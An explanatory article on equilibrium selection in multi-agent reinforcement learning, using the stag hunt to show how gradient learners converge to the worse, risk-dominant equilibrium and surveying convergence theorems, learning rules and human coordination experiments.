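# Equilibrium selection and convergence to poor equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning

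## Games with several equilibria, and agents that learn to play them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that chooses actions and receives rewards, such as a trading program or the controller of a warehouse robot. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, but its reward also depends on what the others do. Often the agents can settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, or equilibrium. Equilibrium selection is the question of which one they reach, or ought to reach. This matters in practice because agents can settle into an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another, and stay there because no agent can increase its reward by changing only its own behaviour.

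### The stag hunt

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of actions. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing an action. It can specify a single action or assign a probability to each one.

The usual example of a game with a good and a bad equilibrium is the stag hunt, which comes from a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. In the story, a deer hunt succeeds only if every man keeps to his post, but any of them will leave it when a hare runs past. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) makes the story precise. A hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else, nobody catches a deer alone, and a share of the deer is worth much more than a hare. Suppose two hunters each get 3 from a shared stag, 2 from a hare, and 0 from hunting stag alone. The payoff table is below, with the row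 player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 3 to 2. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because the stag hunter gains 2 by switching to hare. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and his proof allows for more than one.

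A hunter's best choice depends on what it expects its partner to do. If the partner hunts stag with probability *q*, hunting stag yields 3*q* on average and hunting hare yields 2, so stag is better only when *q* is above 2/3. (Skyrms used payoffs of 4 for the stag and 3 for the hare, which put the threshold at 3/4.) At exactly 2/3 a hunter is indifferent, so there is another equilibrium in which both hunt stag with probability 2/3. This equilibrium is not strict, and each hunter averages 2, the same as from hunting hare. Game theorists call all-stag the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives everyone the highest payoff. They call all-hare the risk-dominant equilibrium because hare is the better choice against a partner equally likely to hunt either, yielding 2 compared with an average of 1.5 for stag.

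Reasoning alone does not move two hare hunters to the better equilibrium. Each can see from the table that they would get 3 instead of 2 if both hunted stag, but hunting hare is still the right choice for each as long as the other does.

### How agents learn to play

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards rather than from examples of correct behaviour. It acts, receives a reward, and changes its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network in a complex environment, but in the stag hunt it is a single number, the probability of hunting stag.

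Policy gradient methods change the policy by small steps in whichever direction raises expected reward. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, work out the step for any game with two players and two actions, and it is short enough to do by hand here. Let one agent hunt stag with probability α and its partner with probability β. The agent's expected reward is

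U = 3αβ + 2(1 − α),

and the slope of this with respect to α is 3β − 2. With a step size of 0.1, each update is therefore

α ← α + 0.1 × (3β − 2),

and the partner does the same with the letters exchanged. The agent's own probability has dropped out of the slope. All that decides the direction is whether the partner's probability is above or below 2/3, the same threshold as before.

If both agents start out hunting stag with probability 0.5, the slope is −0.5 and each moves to 0.45. Each then has a partner slightly less likely to hunt stag, so the slope becomes −0.65 and they move to 0.385, then to about 0.30. The decline speeds up until both always hunt hare. If both start at 0.8 instead, the same rule takes them to 0.84, then 0.892, and eventually to always hunting stag.

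To do this calculation exactly, an agent must know its payoffs and its partner's current policy, as Albrecht and colleagues point out. Practical programs have neither, so they estimate the gradient from play. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) describes this procedure for the stag hunt as a loop in which the agents play their current policies against each other to estimate the gradient, take a step, and repeat. Sampling makes the estimates noisy, but on average they equal the gradient computed above.

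Most of the results on poor equilibria concern independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as a fixed part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that this simplification is accurate while the others' policies are frozen, because the agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, but not when the others learn too. In the worked example, each agent computed its first step as though its partner would stay at 0.5, but by the time the step took effect the partner was at 0.45. Neither agent took into account how its own move towards stag might affect the other's next update.

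Despite this, the method is popular, and Albrecht and colleagues report that it often performs competitively with far more elaborate algorithms. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) states that if all agents learn independently and settle on deterministic strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium can still be a poor one, because everyone hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium of the Stag Hunt.

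Albrecht and colleagues describe how independent learners come to hunt hare. Their agents use Q-learning, keeping a running estimate of what each action earns. Their stag hunt has slightly different payoffs, but the same reasoning applies here. Early in training, the agents act mostly at random. Each soon finds that stag sometimes earns nothing while hare always earns at least 2, so it hunts hare more often. This makes stag even less rewarding for the other agent, which then also hunts hare more often.

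An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium. In the running game, the border between the basins is at 2/3 for two gradient learners that start with equal probabilities. Many convergence theorems do not establish which equilibrium the learners will reach. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, note that policy gradient methods provably converge when they start near a stable equilibrium, but this does not determine which equilibrium they start near. Basins can also be very unequal in size. In the stag hunt environment of *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), where agents could hunt or forage for plants, pairs of independent learners failed in every run to find the higher-paying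 hunting equilibrium.

An equilibrium's basin of attraction depends on the learning rule as well as the game. For a two-stage stag hunt, *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) predicts that agents will end at hare under a standard rule, in which they make noisy best responses and the noise slowly fades, but at stag under a rule designed to find the best joint outcome.

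More exploration is a weaker remedy in the stag hunt than in single-agent learning. There, it is the obvious remedy for premature convergence, in which an agent settles on a behaviour and stops exploring before it finds a better one within reach. A robot might, for example, find a small reward near its starting point and never look further. In the stag hunt, suppose two hare hunters never stop exploring, and each tries stag at random one time in twenty. When one of them tries stag, the other does so only one time in twenty, so stag earns an average of 0.15, compared with 2 for hare. Each agent has explored and correctly estimates that hare is the better action against that partner. They stay with hare because nothing leads them to try stag at the same time and to keep trying it until both estimates change.

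### Three situations that look alike

"The agents ended up somewhere bad" can describe three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

**The one-shot prisoner's dilemma.** Two players each cooperate or defect. In the version Skyrms uses, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 2 each, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Defecting pays exactly 1 more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it is worse for both than mutual cooperation. There is no selection problem here. Learners that end in mutual defection have not overlooked a better equilibrium, because the game does not contain one, and the only way to do better is to change the game. (Learners do not always get as far as the equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues cite an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes of an idealised Q-learner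 which, in some prisoner's dilemmas, never settles down, and earns more on average than it would at the equilibrium.)

Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, uses a rowing boat to distinguish the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma. If two men sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles. Each wants to row if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, either can move the boat alone. When they are in no particular hurry to get home, each would rather sit back whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

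**Agents can settle on one equilibrium when a better one exists.** This can happen in the stag hunt, and in the prisoner's dilemma when the same two players play it repeatedly. Repetition matters because a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other player's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains.

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium. If the other player will defect for ever regardless, cooperating in any round costs 1 and buys nothing later. But consider a strategy Skyrms calls Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Against Trigger, a defector gains 1 now (4 in place of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 in place of 3). If another round follows with probability *p*, the expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 when *p* is above one half.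 Beyond that point two Trigger players are in equilibrium as well. Skyrms takes *p* = 0.6, so that a match lasts 2.5 rounds on average, and adds up the row player's payoffs:

| | Partner plays Trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 4 |
| **Always defect** | 7 | 5 |

This is a stag hunt. Trigger is the better choice only if the partner plays it with probability above 2/3, which happens to be the threshold in the hunting game too. Skyrms says that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust rather than solving it.

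Real strategy sets contain many more than two strategies. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is another conditional cooperator, and the "folk theorems" of game theory establish that sufficiently far-sighted players have an enormous range of equilibria. Roughly, the threat of punishment can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Repetition therefore adds good equilibria, but it also adds to the number of equilibria that players must select among.

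A learner can play a million rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in training and still face the one-shot game. It faces the repeated game only if its policy can depend on the other player's past moves and the reward it maximises includes future rounds. If either condition fails, it cannot learn Trigger.

Independent learners can get stuck in a poor equilibrium even when they share one reward and so have no conflict. Suppose the two hunters pool their catch and each receives the total, which is 6 if both hunt stag, 4 if both hunt hare, and 2 if one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. If both are hunting hare, an agent that switches alone cuts the shared reward from 4 to 2, so all-hare is still a strict equilibrium.

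A single controller that chose both actions would avoid the trap, since it could compare 6 with 4 directly. Garrido-Merchán warns against applying that conclusion to agents that learn and choose separately, because a game with a common reward is equivalent to a single-agent problem only for a central planner. Central control also becomes harder as agents are added, because the number of joint actions grows quickly. In one small foraging task that Albrecht and colleagues use, three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five agents have 7,776. A central policy also has to communicate with every agent, which is not always possible.

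### What "poor" can mean

The strongest objection to an equilibrium is that another outcome Pareto-dominates it, meaning that the other outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome dominates it. All-hare is not Pareto-optimal, because all-stag is better for both hunters. Pareto optimality and equilibrium are separate properties, although *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists Pareto optimality as a type of equilibrium. For example, mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is Pareto-optimal but is not an equilibrium. In a purely competitive game, every outcome is Pareto-optimal, because one player's gain is always another's loss.

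A weaker complaint about an equilibrium is that it yields less total reward than another outcome. This can be true even of a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each may stay on course or swerve. With the payoffs Albrecht and colleagues use, a driver who stays while the other swerves gets 7 and the other gets 2. That outcome is an equilibrium, and it is Pareto-optimal because any change that helps the driver who swerved hurts the other. Its total is 9, compared with 12 if both swerve (which is not an equilibrium) and slightly over 9 in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise. Calling the 7–2 outcome poor therefore requires the further assumption that rewards can be added across agents. *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating language-model agents, makes that assumption and concludes that if learning keeps reaching the lower-total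 equilibrium with a probability that does not shrink, the accumulated loss grows in proportion to time, even though the agents are at an equilibrium at every step.

Both complaints concern only the payoffs of the agents in the game. Two shops whose pricing programs learn to keep prices high may have found the equilibrium that is best for the shops by either test, but their customers pay more because the programs have learned to cooperate, as players do when they hunt stag together. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) links equilibrium selection to collusion in its title.

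## What theorems show about gradient learners

Two gradient learners that both hunt hare will keep hunting hare. If x and y are the two agents' probabilities of hunting stag, the slopes from the worked example are 3y − 2 for the first agent and 3x − 2 for the second. When both agents hunt hare, x and y are both 0, so both slopes are −2. Each update would lower the probabilities further, but they can't go below zero, so they stay at zero.

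In each agent's expected reward, the gain from hunting stag comes entirely from the term 3xy. When both probabilities are small, this term is much smaller than the reward the agents give up by hunting fewer hares. Suppose both agents raise their probability of hunting stag from 0 to 0.1. They now hunt stag together 1% of the time, but each hunts stag alone 9% of the time, and each agent's average reward drops from 2 to 1.83. If they keep raising their probabilities together, the average falls to 1.67 when both reach 1/3 and returns to 2 only when both reach 2/3. Agents taking small steps would therefore earn less than they did at the start for most of the way, even if they had agreed to move together.

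A central controller could shift probability directly from "both hare" to "both stag", and any such shift would raise both rewards. Separate learners cannot do this because they choose independently, so the probability that both hunt stag is always xy, the product of their individual probabilities of hunting stag.

The same holds near any strict equilibrium. At the equilibrium, an agent lowers its expected return by shifting probability to another action. Near the equilibrium, the other agents' policies are only slightly different, so the shift still lowers the agent's return, and each agent's own gradient still points back toward it.

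### Convergence near a stable equilibrium

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, turn this into a theorem about stochastic games. In these games the agents move through a finite set of states, and their actions affect both their rewards and the next state. Let π be the list of all the agents' policies, π\* an equilibrium, and v(π) the list of gradients, each taken with respect to that agent's own policy. An equilibrium is stable if

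⟨v(π), π − π\*⟩ < 0 for every π ≠ π\* close enough to π\*.

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add". π − π\* is the displacement from the equilibrium to the agents' current policies, so a negative result means that the gradients, taken together, point back towards the equilibrium.

Around all-hare, the expression is x(3y − 2) + y(3x − 2), which equals −0.34 when both probabilities are 0.1. The matching expression around all-stag equals −0.14 when both are 0.9. Both equilibria are therefore stable. The mixed equilibrium at (2/3, 2/3) is unstable, because if both probabilities drift above 2/3, or both below, the gradients move them further away.

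The theorem covers agents that repeatedly take a step along their estimated gradient and then project the result back onto valid probabilities. If the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate, agents that start close enough to a stable equilibrium converge to it with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired by using small enough steps. This holds for exact gradients and for noisy ones, including gradients that agents estimate from their rewards alone.

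Strict equilibria attract gradient learners especially strongly because the gradient does not shrink to zero as the agents approach. For example, the slope is still −2 at the all-hare corner. Giannou and colleagues show that a variant of the update, which accumulates gradient steps before projecting, reaches such an equilibrium exactly, in a finite number of updates.

The stability condition does not depend on how much the agents earn. All-stag and all-hare both satisfy it, and the pull towards hare is stronger (a slope of magnitude 2, compared with 1 for stag). The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Giannou and colleagues explain that a global guarantee is impossible without further assumptions, because a game can have several equilibria as well as cycles. Without such assumptions, the strongest provable guarantee depends on where learning starts.

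### The basins in the running game

In the stag hunt, we can calculate what fraction of starting points leads to each equilibrium. Let x and y be the two agents' probabilities of hunting stag, and suppose the starting point (x, y) is drawn uniformly from the unit square. With small steps, x changes at the rate 3y − 2 and y at the rate 3x − 2.

Adding the two rates shows that x + y changes at the rate 3(x + y) − 4, so the sum grows if it starts above 4/3 and shrinks if it starts below. Subtracting them shows that x − y changes at the rate −3(x − y), so the difference between the agents shrinks towards zero as both move towards one corner. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle, which paths approach along the line x + y = 4/3 and leave in every other direction.

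That line is the border between the basins. The starts above it form a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 2/3, whose area is 2/9. So 22% of starts reach stag and 78% reach hare.

One agent can start below the 2/3 threshold and still end at stag. Suppose two agents start with stag probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which add up to 1.4, and use a step size of 0.1. The first agent's slope is −0.5 and the second's is 0.7, so they move to 0.85 and 0.57. Two updates later they are at about 0.81 and 0.67, both above the threshold, and both go on to stag.

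*Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (Liu and Fang, 2023) leaves out these starts. It gives the probability of reaching stag as e²/(1 + e)², where e is the gain from hunting stag beside a stag hunter divided by the loss from hunting stag beside a hare hunter. In the running game the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, so e = 1/2 and the formula gives 1/9. This is the area of the small square in which both agents start above the threshold. The correct probability is twice as large, 2e²/(1 + e)², whenever e is at most 1.

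*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* gives only an upper bound, which is the probability that at least one agent starts above the threshold. This equals (2e + e²)/(1 + 2e + e²), or 5/9 here. The bound is correct but loose, and it becomes much looser as hunting stag alone gets more dangerous.

The paper's own experiments used dangerous games. Two stag hunters got 4 each, two hare hunters got 1 each, and a hare hunter beside a stag hunter got 3. The lone stag hunter got −5, −20, −50 or −100. The learning method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of policy gradient, with 10 runs for each penalty. The agents rarely reached stag, and they did so less often as the penalty grew. For plain gradient learners with uniform starts, the bound and the exact share compare as follows:

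| Lone stag hunter gets | e | Upper bound | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1/6 | 27% | 4% |
| −100 | 1/101 | 2% | 0.02% |

The paper concludes from the bound that the number of restarts needed for a fixed chance of success grows at least as fast as 1/e. The exact share implies that it grows as 1/e², with an average of about 5,200 restarts for the harshest penalty.

Assuming uniformly distributed starting policies may also overstate how often agents learn to play stag. A freshly initialised neural policy usually gives its actions nearly equal probabilities, so both agents start with a probability of playing stag close to 0.5. In the running game, that starting point is well inside the hare basin.

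### How the learning rule moves the border

The figure of 2/9 depends on the learning rule as well as the game. Under two-population replicator dynamics, an evolutionary rule, the first agent's rate becomes x(1 − x)(3y − 2) and the second's y(1 − y)(3x − 2). The equilibria stay where they were, but the border moves.

To find the new border, divide one rate by the other and integrate. The ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y) stays constant along every path, and at the saddle it equals 1. Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling the factor x − y leaves

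x + y = x² + xy + y².

This curve runs from (0, 1) through the saddle to (1, 0). The area above it is 2/3 − 2π/(9√3), so about 26% of starting points reach stag.

The start (0.95, 0.35) shows where the extra 4% comes from. Plain gradient learners end at hare from this start because its sum, 1.30, is just under 4/3. Under replicator dynamics, the first agent is already nearly certain to play stag, so its factor x(1 − x) is only 0.05, compared with 0.23 for its partner. Its probability of playing stag therefore changes little while its partner's rises, and both end at stag.

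Most neural policies use a softmax, which converts unbounded scores into probabilities. With two actions, a single score θ is enough. The gradient with respect to θ is x(1 − x)(3y − 2), and a small change in θ changes x by x(1 − x) times as much, so the slowing factor x(1 − x) appears twice in the rate at which x changes. Numerical integration gives a stag share of about 30%.

The last column below gives the approximate number of updates, at step size 0.1, that an agent needs to raise its probability of hunting stag from 1% to 50% when its partner always hunts stag.

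| Learning rule | Rate of change of x | Starts reaching stag | Updates from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3y − 2 | 22% | 5 |
| Replicator dynamics | x(1 − x)(3y − 2) | 26% | 46 |
| Softmax gradient | x²(1 − x)²(3y − 2) | 30% | 1,080 |

Relative learning speeds also affect the stag share. If one plain gradient learner takes steps four times as large as the other's, the border tilts and the share rises from 22% to 25%. As this ratio grows, the share approaches 1/3, because the outcome then depends only on the slower agent's starting point.

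Changing both step sizes by the same factor does not move the border, as long as the steps stay small. Consistent with this, plain policy gradient in a stag hunt experiment by Shcherbinin and colleagues reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27.0% of a 21-by-21 grid of starts, and from 27.2% after they rescaled its learning rate to match the larger updates of another method.

### Why softmax policies are slow to leave

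A single learner facing a fixed environment does not have this selection problem. The analysis by Giannou and colleagues relies on a property called gradient dominance, which earlier work had established for single agents. Under this property, an agent can gain no more by changing its own policy than a constant times the improvement its gradient indicates. If the gradient indicates no improvement, the agent has no better policy given what the others do.

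That makes a single agent's policy optimal, but with several agents it guarantees only that their policies form a Nash equilibrium, so they can still stop at a poor one such as all-hare.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved the corresponding single-agent result for softmax policies. A tabular policy, which has a separate score for each action in each state, converges to the best policy if it follows exact gradients with suitably small steps and every state can occur at the start. Convergence can be extremely slow. In the table above, a softmax agent that starts with a 1% chance of choosing stag needs about 1,080 updates to reach 50%, even though stag is the better choice throughout. Starting from 0.1%, it needs more than 10,000.

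With two learners, this slowness makes the all-hare equilibrium harder to escape. Near all-hare, a softmax agent's probability x of hunting stag falls at the rate 2x². After 1,000 updates at step size 0.1 it is about 0.005, and after 10,000 it is about 0.0005. If the agent then gets a new partner that always hunts stag, hunting stag becomes the better choice, but the agent needs roughly twice as many updates to return to even odds as it has already spent near all-hare.

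Agents that are nearly certain to choose one action barely change their policies. This enlarges the stag basin, because a committed stag hunter keeps hunting stag while its partner learns to do the same, but it also makes hare harder to leave when both agents are committed to it.

### What sampling noise can and cannot do

These calculations use exact gradients, whereas practical agents estimate them from play. REINFORCE, a standard estimator, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken. For an agent that adjusts x directly, the estimate is 3/x after a shared stag, 0 after hunting stag alone, and −2/(1 − x) after hunting hare. These estimates average to the exact gradient, 3y − 2, but the estimate after a shared stag is very large when x is small.

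Suppose both agents hunt stag with probability 0.01 and use a step size of 0.1. On average, they both hunt stag in one round out of 10,000. Each then gets an estimate of 300, and the update raises both probabilities to 1, so in this case noise does let the agents escape the poor equilibrium.

However, the agents are unlikely to stay at 0.01 long enough for the lucky round to occur. One ordinary round of hare hunting lowers x by about 0.2, which takes it to zero, and the agent never samples stag again. Giannou and colleagues analyse a common safeguard in which each agent chooses at random with some small probability ε. This bounds the variance of the estimates, which would otherwise grow without limit as an action's probability approached zero, but also biases them slightly. With ε = 0.02, each agent keeps trying stag 1% of the time, so the lucky round keeps recurring.

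The same safeguard undermines all-stag. When both agents are hunting stag, a single exploratory hare hunt gives an agent an estimate of −200 and makes it hunt hare with certainty. This happens to one agent or the other about once in 50 rounds. The agents then return to all-stag if the one hunting hare explores first, and move to all-hare if its partner explores first. They spend nearly all their time at all-hare because leaving it requires both agents to explore in the same round, whereas they can leave all-stag by exploring one after the other.

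Smaller steps make these jumps smaller but also less useful. At a step size of 0.001, a shared stag raises both probabilities by only 0.3, and the agents slide back. Giannou and colleagues point out that an unlucky run of noise can always carry learners out of a basin, however close to the equilibrium they start. Their theorem requires small, shrinking steps, which make such an escape unlikely from a poor equilibrium as well as from a good one.

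Softmax policies gain even less from a lucky round in which both agents hunt stag, because their gradient estimates do not divide by the small probability of hunting stag. If each agent hunts stag with probability 1%, one such round raises that probability to only about 1.3%, and roughly 150 rounds of hare hunting undo the gain.

As explained earlier, more exploration alone does not help two hare hunters, but exploration is more likely to work if it leads both agents to favour stag at once. Liu and Fang had agents learn the whole distribution of returns from each action in a ten-round stag hunt. Hunting hare had the higher average return, but hunting stag had a longer upper tail, which the average does not show. So they gave the agents a bonus for actions with a high potential return and reduced it during training. They report that their agents reliably learned to hunt stag together. The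 bonus probably works because it pushes both agents towards stag during the same period.

### Where other games differ

In the stag hunt, every starting point off the dividing line leads to a strict equilibrium, but this does not hold in many other games. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, so there is no equilibrium selection problem. Gradient learners that take very small steps still never settle. They circle the equilibrium because each player's change gives the other a reason to change in turn.

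*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) studies a standard model from control theory. Several players steer one system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and their inputs. Each player sets its input as a linear function of the state and tries to minimize a loss that is quadratic in the state and in its own input. Policy gradient is known to converge to the optimum with a single player, but the paper shows that it is not guaranteed to converge with several.

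In the multi-player games that one theorem covers, the players' gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium, so the learners cannot come to rest anywhere else. But the equilibrium can be a saddle point, and then players who start at a random point near it will almost surely move away, however small their steps.

The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt repels learners in the same way, but this is harmless because they can converge to either of two stable equilibria instead. A linear-quadratic game can have a single equilibrium, and if it is a saddle, the learners have no other equilibrium to converge to. Mazumdar and colleagues generated many two-player games that meet their conditions for avoidance, which suggests that such games are not rare. When learners in their simulations missed the equilibrium, they converged to stable cycles with no obvious relation to it.

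These results are consistent with the convergence theorem of Giannou and colleagues, which assumes that the equilibrium is stable, and they show how much that assumption can exclude.

Global convergence is possible in games with more structure. In a potential game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its strategy. Gradient learners therefore all follow the gradient of the same function. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the idea to games with states and prove that independent policy gradient converges to Nash policies. The time required grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy.

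A Markov potential game can contain states in which the agents' immediate interests are directly opposed. A game can also fail to be a Markov potential game even though each of its states, taken alone, is a potential game.

According to Giannou and colleagues, existing guarantees for this class apply to the best policy profile that appears during training. They do not ensure that the agents' final policies are close to an equilibrium, which matters for agents that learn while in use.

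Even a stronger convergence guarantee would not ensure that agents reach the better equilibrium. The stag hunt in the running example is a potential game, with potential 3xy − 2x − 2y. The potential is 0 at all-hare, −1 at all-stag and −4/3 at the saddle. All-hare is therefore the global maximum, even though it pays both agents less than all-stag, and a learning process that always found the global maximum would always choose hare.

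Finally, a single learner can also converge to a poor equilibrium when it cannot see the full state of its environment. *Training Equilibria in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper by Langosco, Krueger and Gleave, finds that policy gradient and Q-learning can converge to policies that are stable under further training but strictly inferior, even when the agent explores fully and its policy is flexible. This happens because the agent's past actions influence the hidden state, so the best action now depends on what the agent tends to do at other times.

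In a single-agent version of the stag hunt, the agent acts twice, without knowing whether it has already acted or what it did. It gets 6 for choosing stag both times, 4 for choosing hare both times, and 2 for one of each. If it chooses stag with probability x, its expected reward is 6x² − 4x + 4, which falls as x rises whenever x is below 1/3. An agent that follows the gradient from x = 0.2 therefore converges to hare, even though it tries both actions often at first.

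The agent can do better if it remembers its first action. After a first stag, a second stag brings the total to 6, while switching to hare brings it to 2. As long as the agent keeps trying stag first, it learns to follow one stag with another. Starting with stag is then worth 6 and starting with hare 4, so it switches to stag. Memory helps the agent learn to always choose stag, even though carrying out that policy requires no memory. Langosco and colleagues report that memory likewise helped learners reach a higher-reward equilibrium even when an optimal policy without memory existed. In their experiments, adding random noise to a policy's parameters also helped it escape from inferior equilibria.

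## Criteria for choosing among equilibria, and how people choose

Gradient learners end at whichever equilibrium their starting point and learning rule lead to. Game theorists have mostly asked instead which equilibrium players would choose if they could read the payoff table and reason about each other before acting. They have proposed several answers, and experimenters have tested some of them on people.

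### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Most methods for narrowing down a game's equilibria test whether players would stick to an equilibrium if everyone already expected it. Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) explains that this is little help in games like the stag hunt, because every strict equilibrium passes the test. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) ranks strict equilibria against each other using two criteria.

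Payoff dominance selects all-stag, which gives both hunters a higher payoff than all-hare. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 from all-stag and 2 from all-hare, so the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 2 = 4, and all-hare is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, this always agrees with a simpler test, which picks the action that does better against a partner who chooses by coin toss.

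Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance where the criteria conflict. The argument is that two rational hunters can both see that all-stag is better for both, and each knows that the other sees it, so neither has any reason to fear that the other will hunt hare.

Hunting stag is rational only for a hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag. The partner is in the same position, so reasoning about each other's expectations gives neither hunter an independent reason to choose stag. They would both hunt stag if they decided as a group, but they decide separately. In 1995 Harsanyi stopped ranking payoff dominance above risk dominance and made risk dominance the criterion, so that selection depended on each player's own incentives rather than the pair's interests.

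Part of this dispute comes from confusing recommendations with predictions. All-stag is hard to fault as advice to two hunters who can make binding commitments, or to an engineer who sets both agents' policies. Stag is poor advice to one hunter who knows nothing about the partner, because hare has the higher expected payoff if the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. We can't tell from either recommendation what people or programs will actually do.

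An independent learner cannot use payoff dominance in the way Harsanyi and Selten intended. It may learn that stag sometimes gives a payoff of 3, but it cannot infer that its partner has learned this too and will act on it. Risk dominance requires much less of the learner. If its partner starts at even odds, the learner's first update applies the coin-toss test, because the slope there is stag's expected payoff minus hare's, or 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

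### Promises and shared cues

*Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (Aumann, 1990) argues that letting the hunters talk may achieve nothing. In a slight variant of the running game, a hunter who chooses hare gets 2.5 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare, because they then compete for hares. All-stag and all-hare are still strict equilibria. But a hunter who has decided on hare now wants the partner to hunt stag, and will therefore promise to hunt stag, just as a hunter who intends to hunt stag would. The promise therefore carries no information about what the speaker will do.

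In the running game, hunting hare yields 2 whatever the partner does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying. Clark and colleagues tested both kinds of game in 2001 and found that talk was not very effective when hare hunters had a reason to lie. Removing that reason did not make talk more effective, even though it would seem to make promises more credible. Many people in that version used their messages to agree on the worse equilibrium.

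Communication helped much more in another stag hunt experiment, in which one player sent a written signal before acting. Pairs then mostly reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, whereas without signals the risk-dominant one generally prevailed. In a prisoner's dilemma version, players also usually signalled cooperation, but neither senders nor receivers cooperated often. So a promise can move people from one equilibrium to another even where it cannot keep them at an outcome that is not an equilibrium. It is unclear why the stag hunt results differ so much, although the form of the messages may matter.

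Players can sometimes coordinate without communicating. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) called an outcome a focal point if it stands out so clearly that each player expects the others to pick it. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) reported a 1990 experiment in which people had to name a year or an English city. Many gave their birth year or home town when they said whatever came to mind, but most chose 1990 and London when they were paid for matching a stranger's answer.

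A better payoff can itself make an equilibrium focal. In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low. They earn more if both choose High than if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. In one set of experiments, more than 96% of players coordinated on High. This isn't evidence that people favor payoff dominance over risk dominance, because both criteria select High in this game.

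Focal points depend on shared culture, or at least on labels that mean the same thing to everyone. To an independent learner, actions are usually numbered outputs, and "stag" has no meaning beyond the rewards that follow it. Signals sent over a communication channel also start without meaning, so the agents must learn what they mean while learning to hunt. If both agents hunt hare whatever the signal, the signals don't affect their rewards, and the agents can't learn meanings from them.

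### Why slight uncertainty favours hare

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, derived risk dominance differently. They showed that a small amount of private uncertainty about the payoffs can leave only one equilibrium.

Suppose the hare's value, previously fixed at 2, now varies widely from one hunt to the next, sometimes exceeding 3 and sometimes falling below 0. Each hunter gets a private estimate that is within 0.1 of the true value. Two hunters who choose stag still get 3 each, and a lone stag hunter still gets 0.

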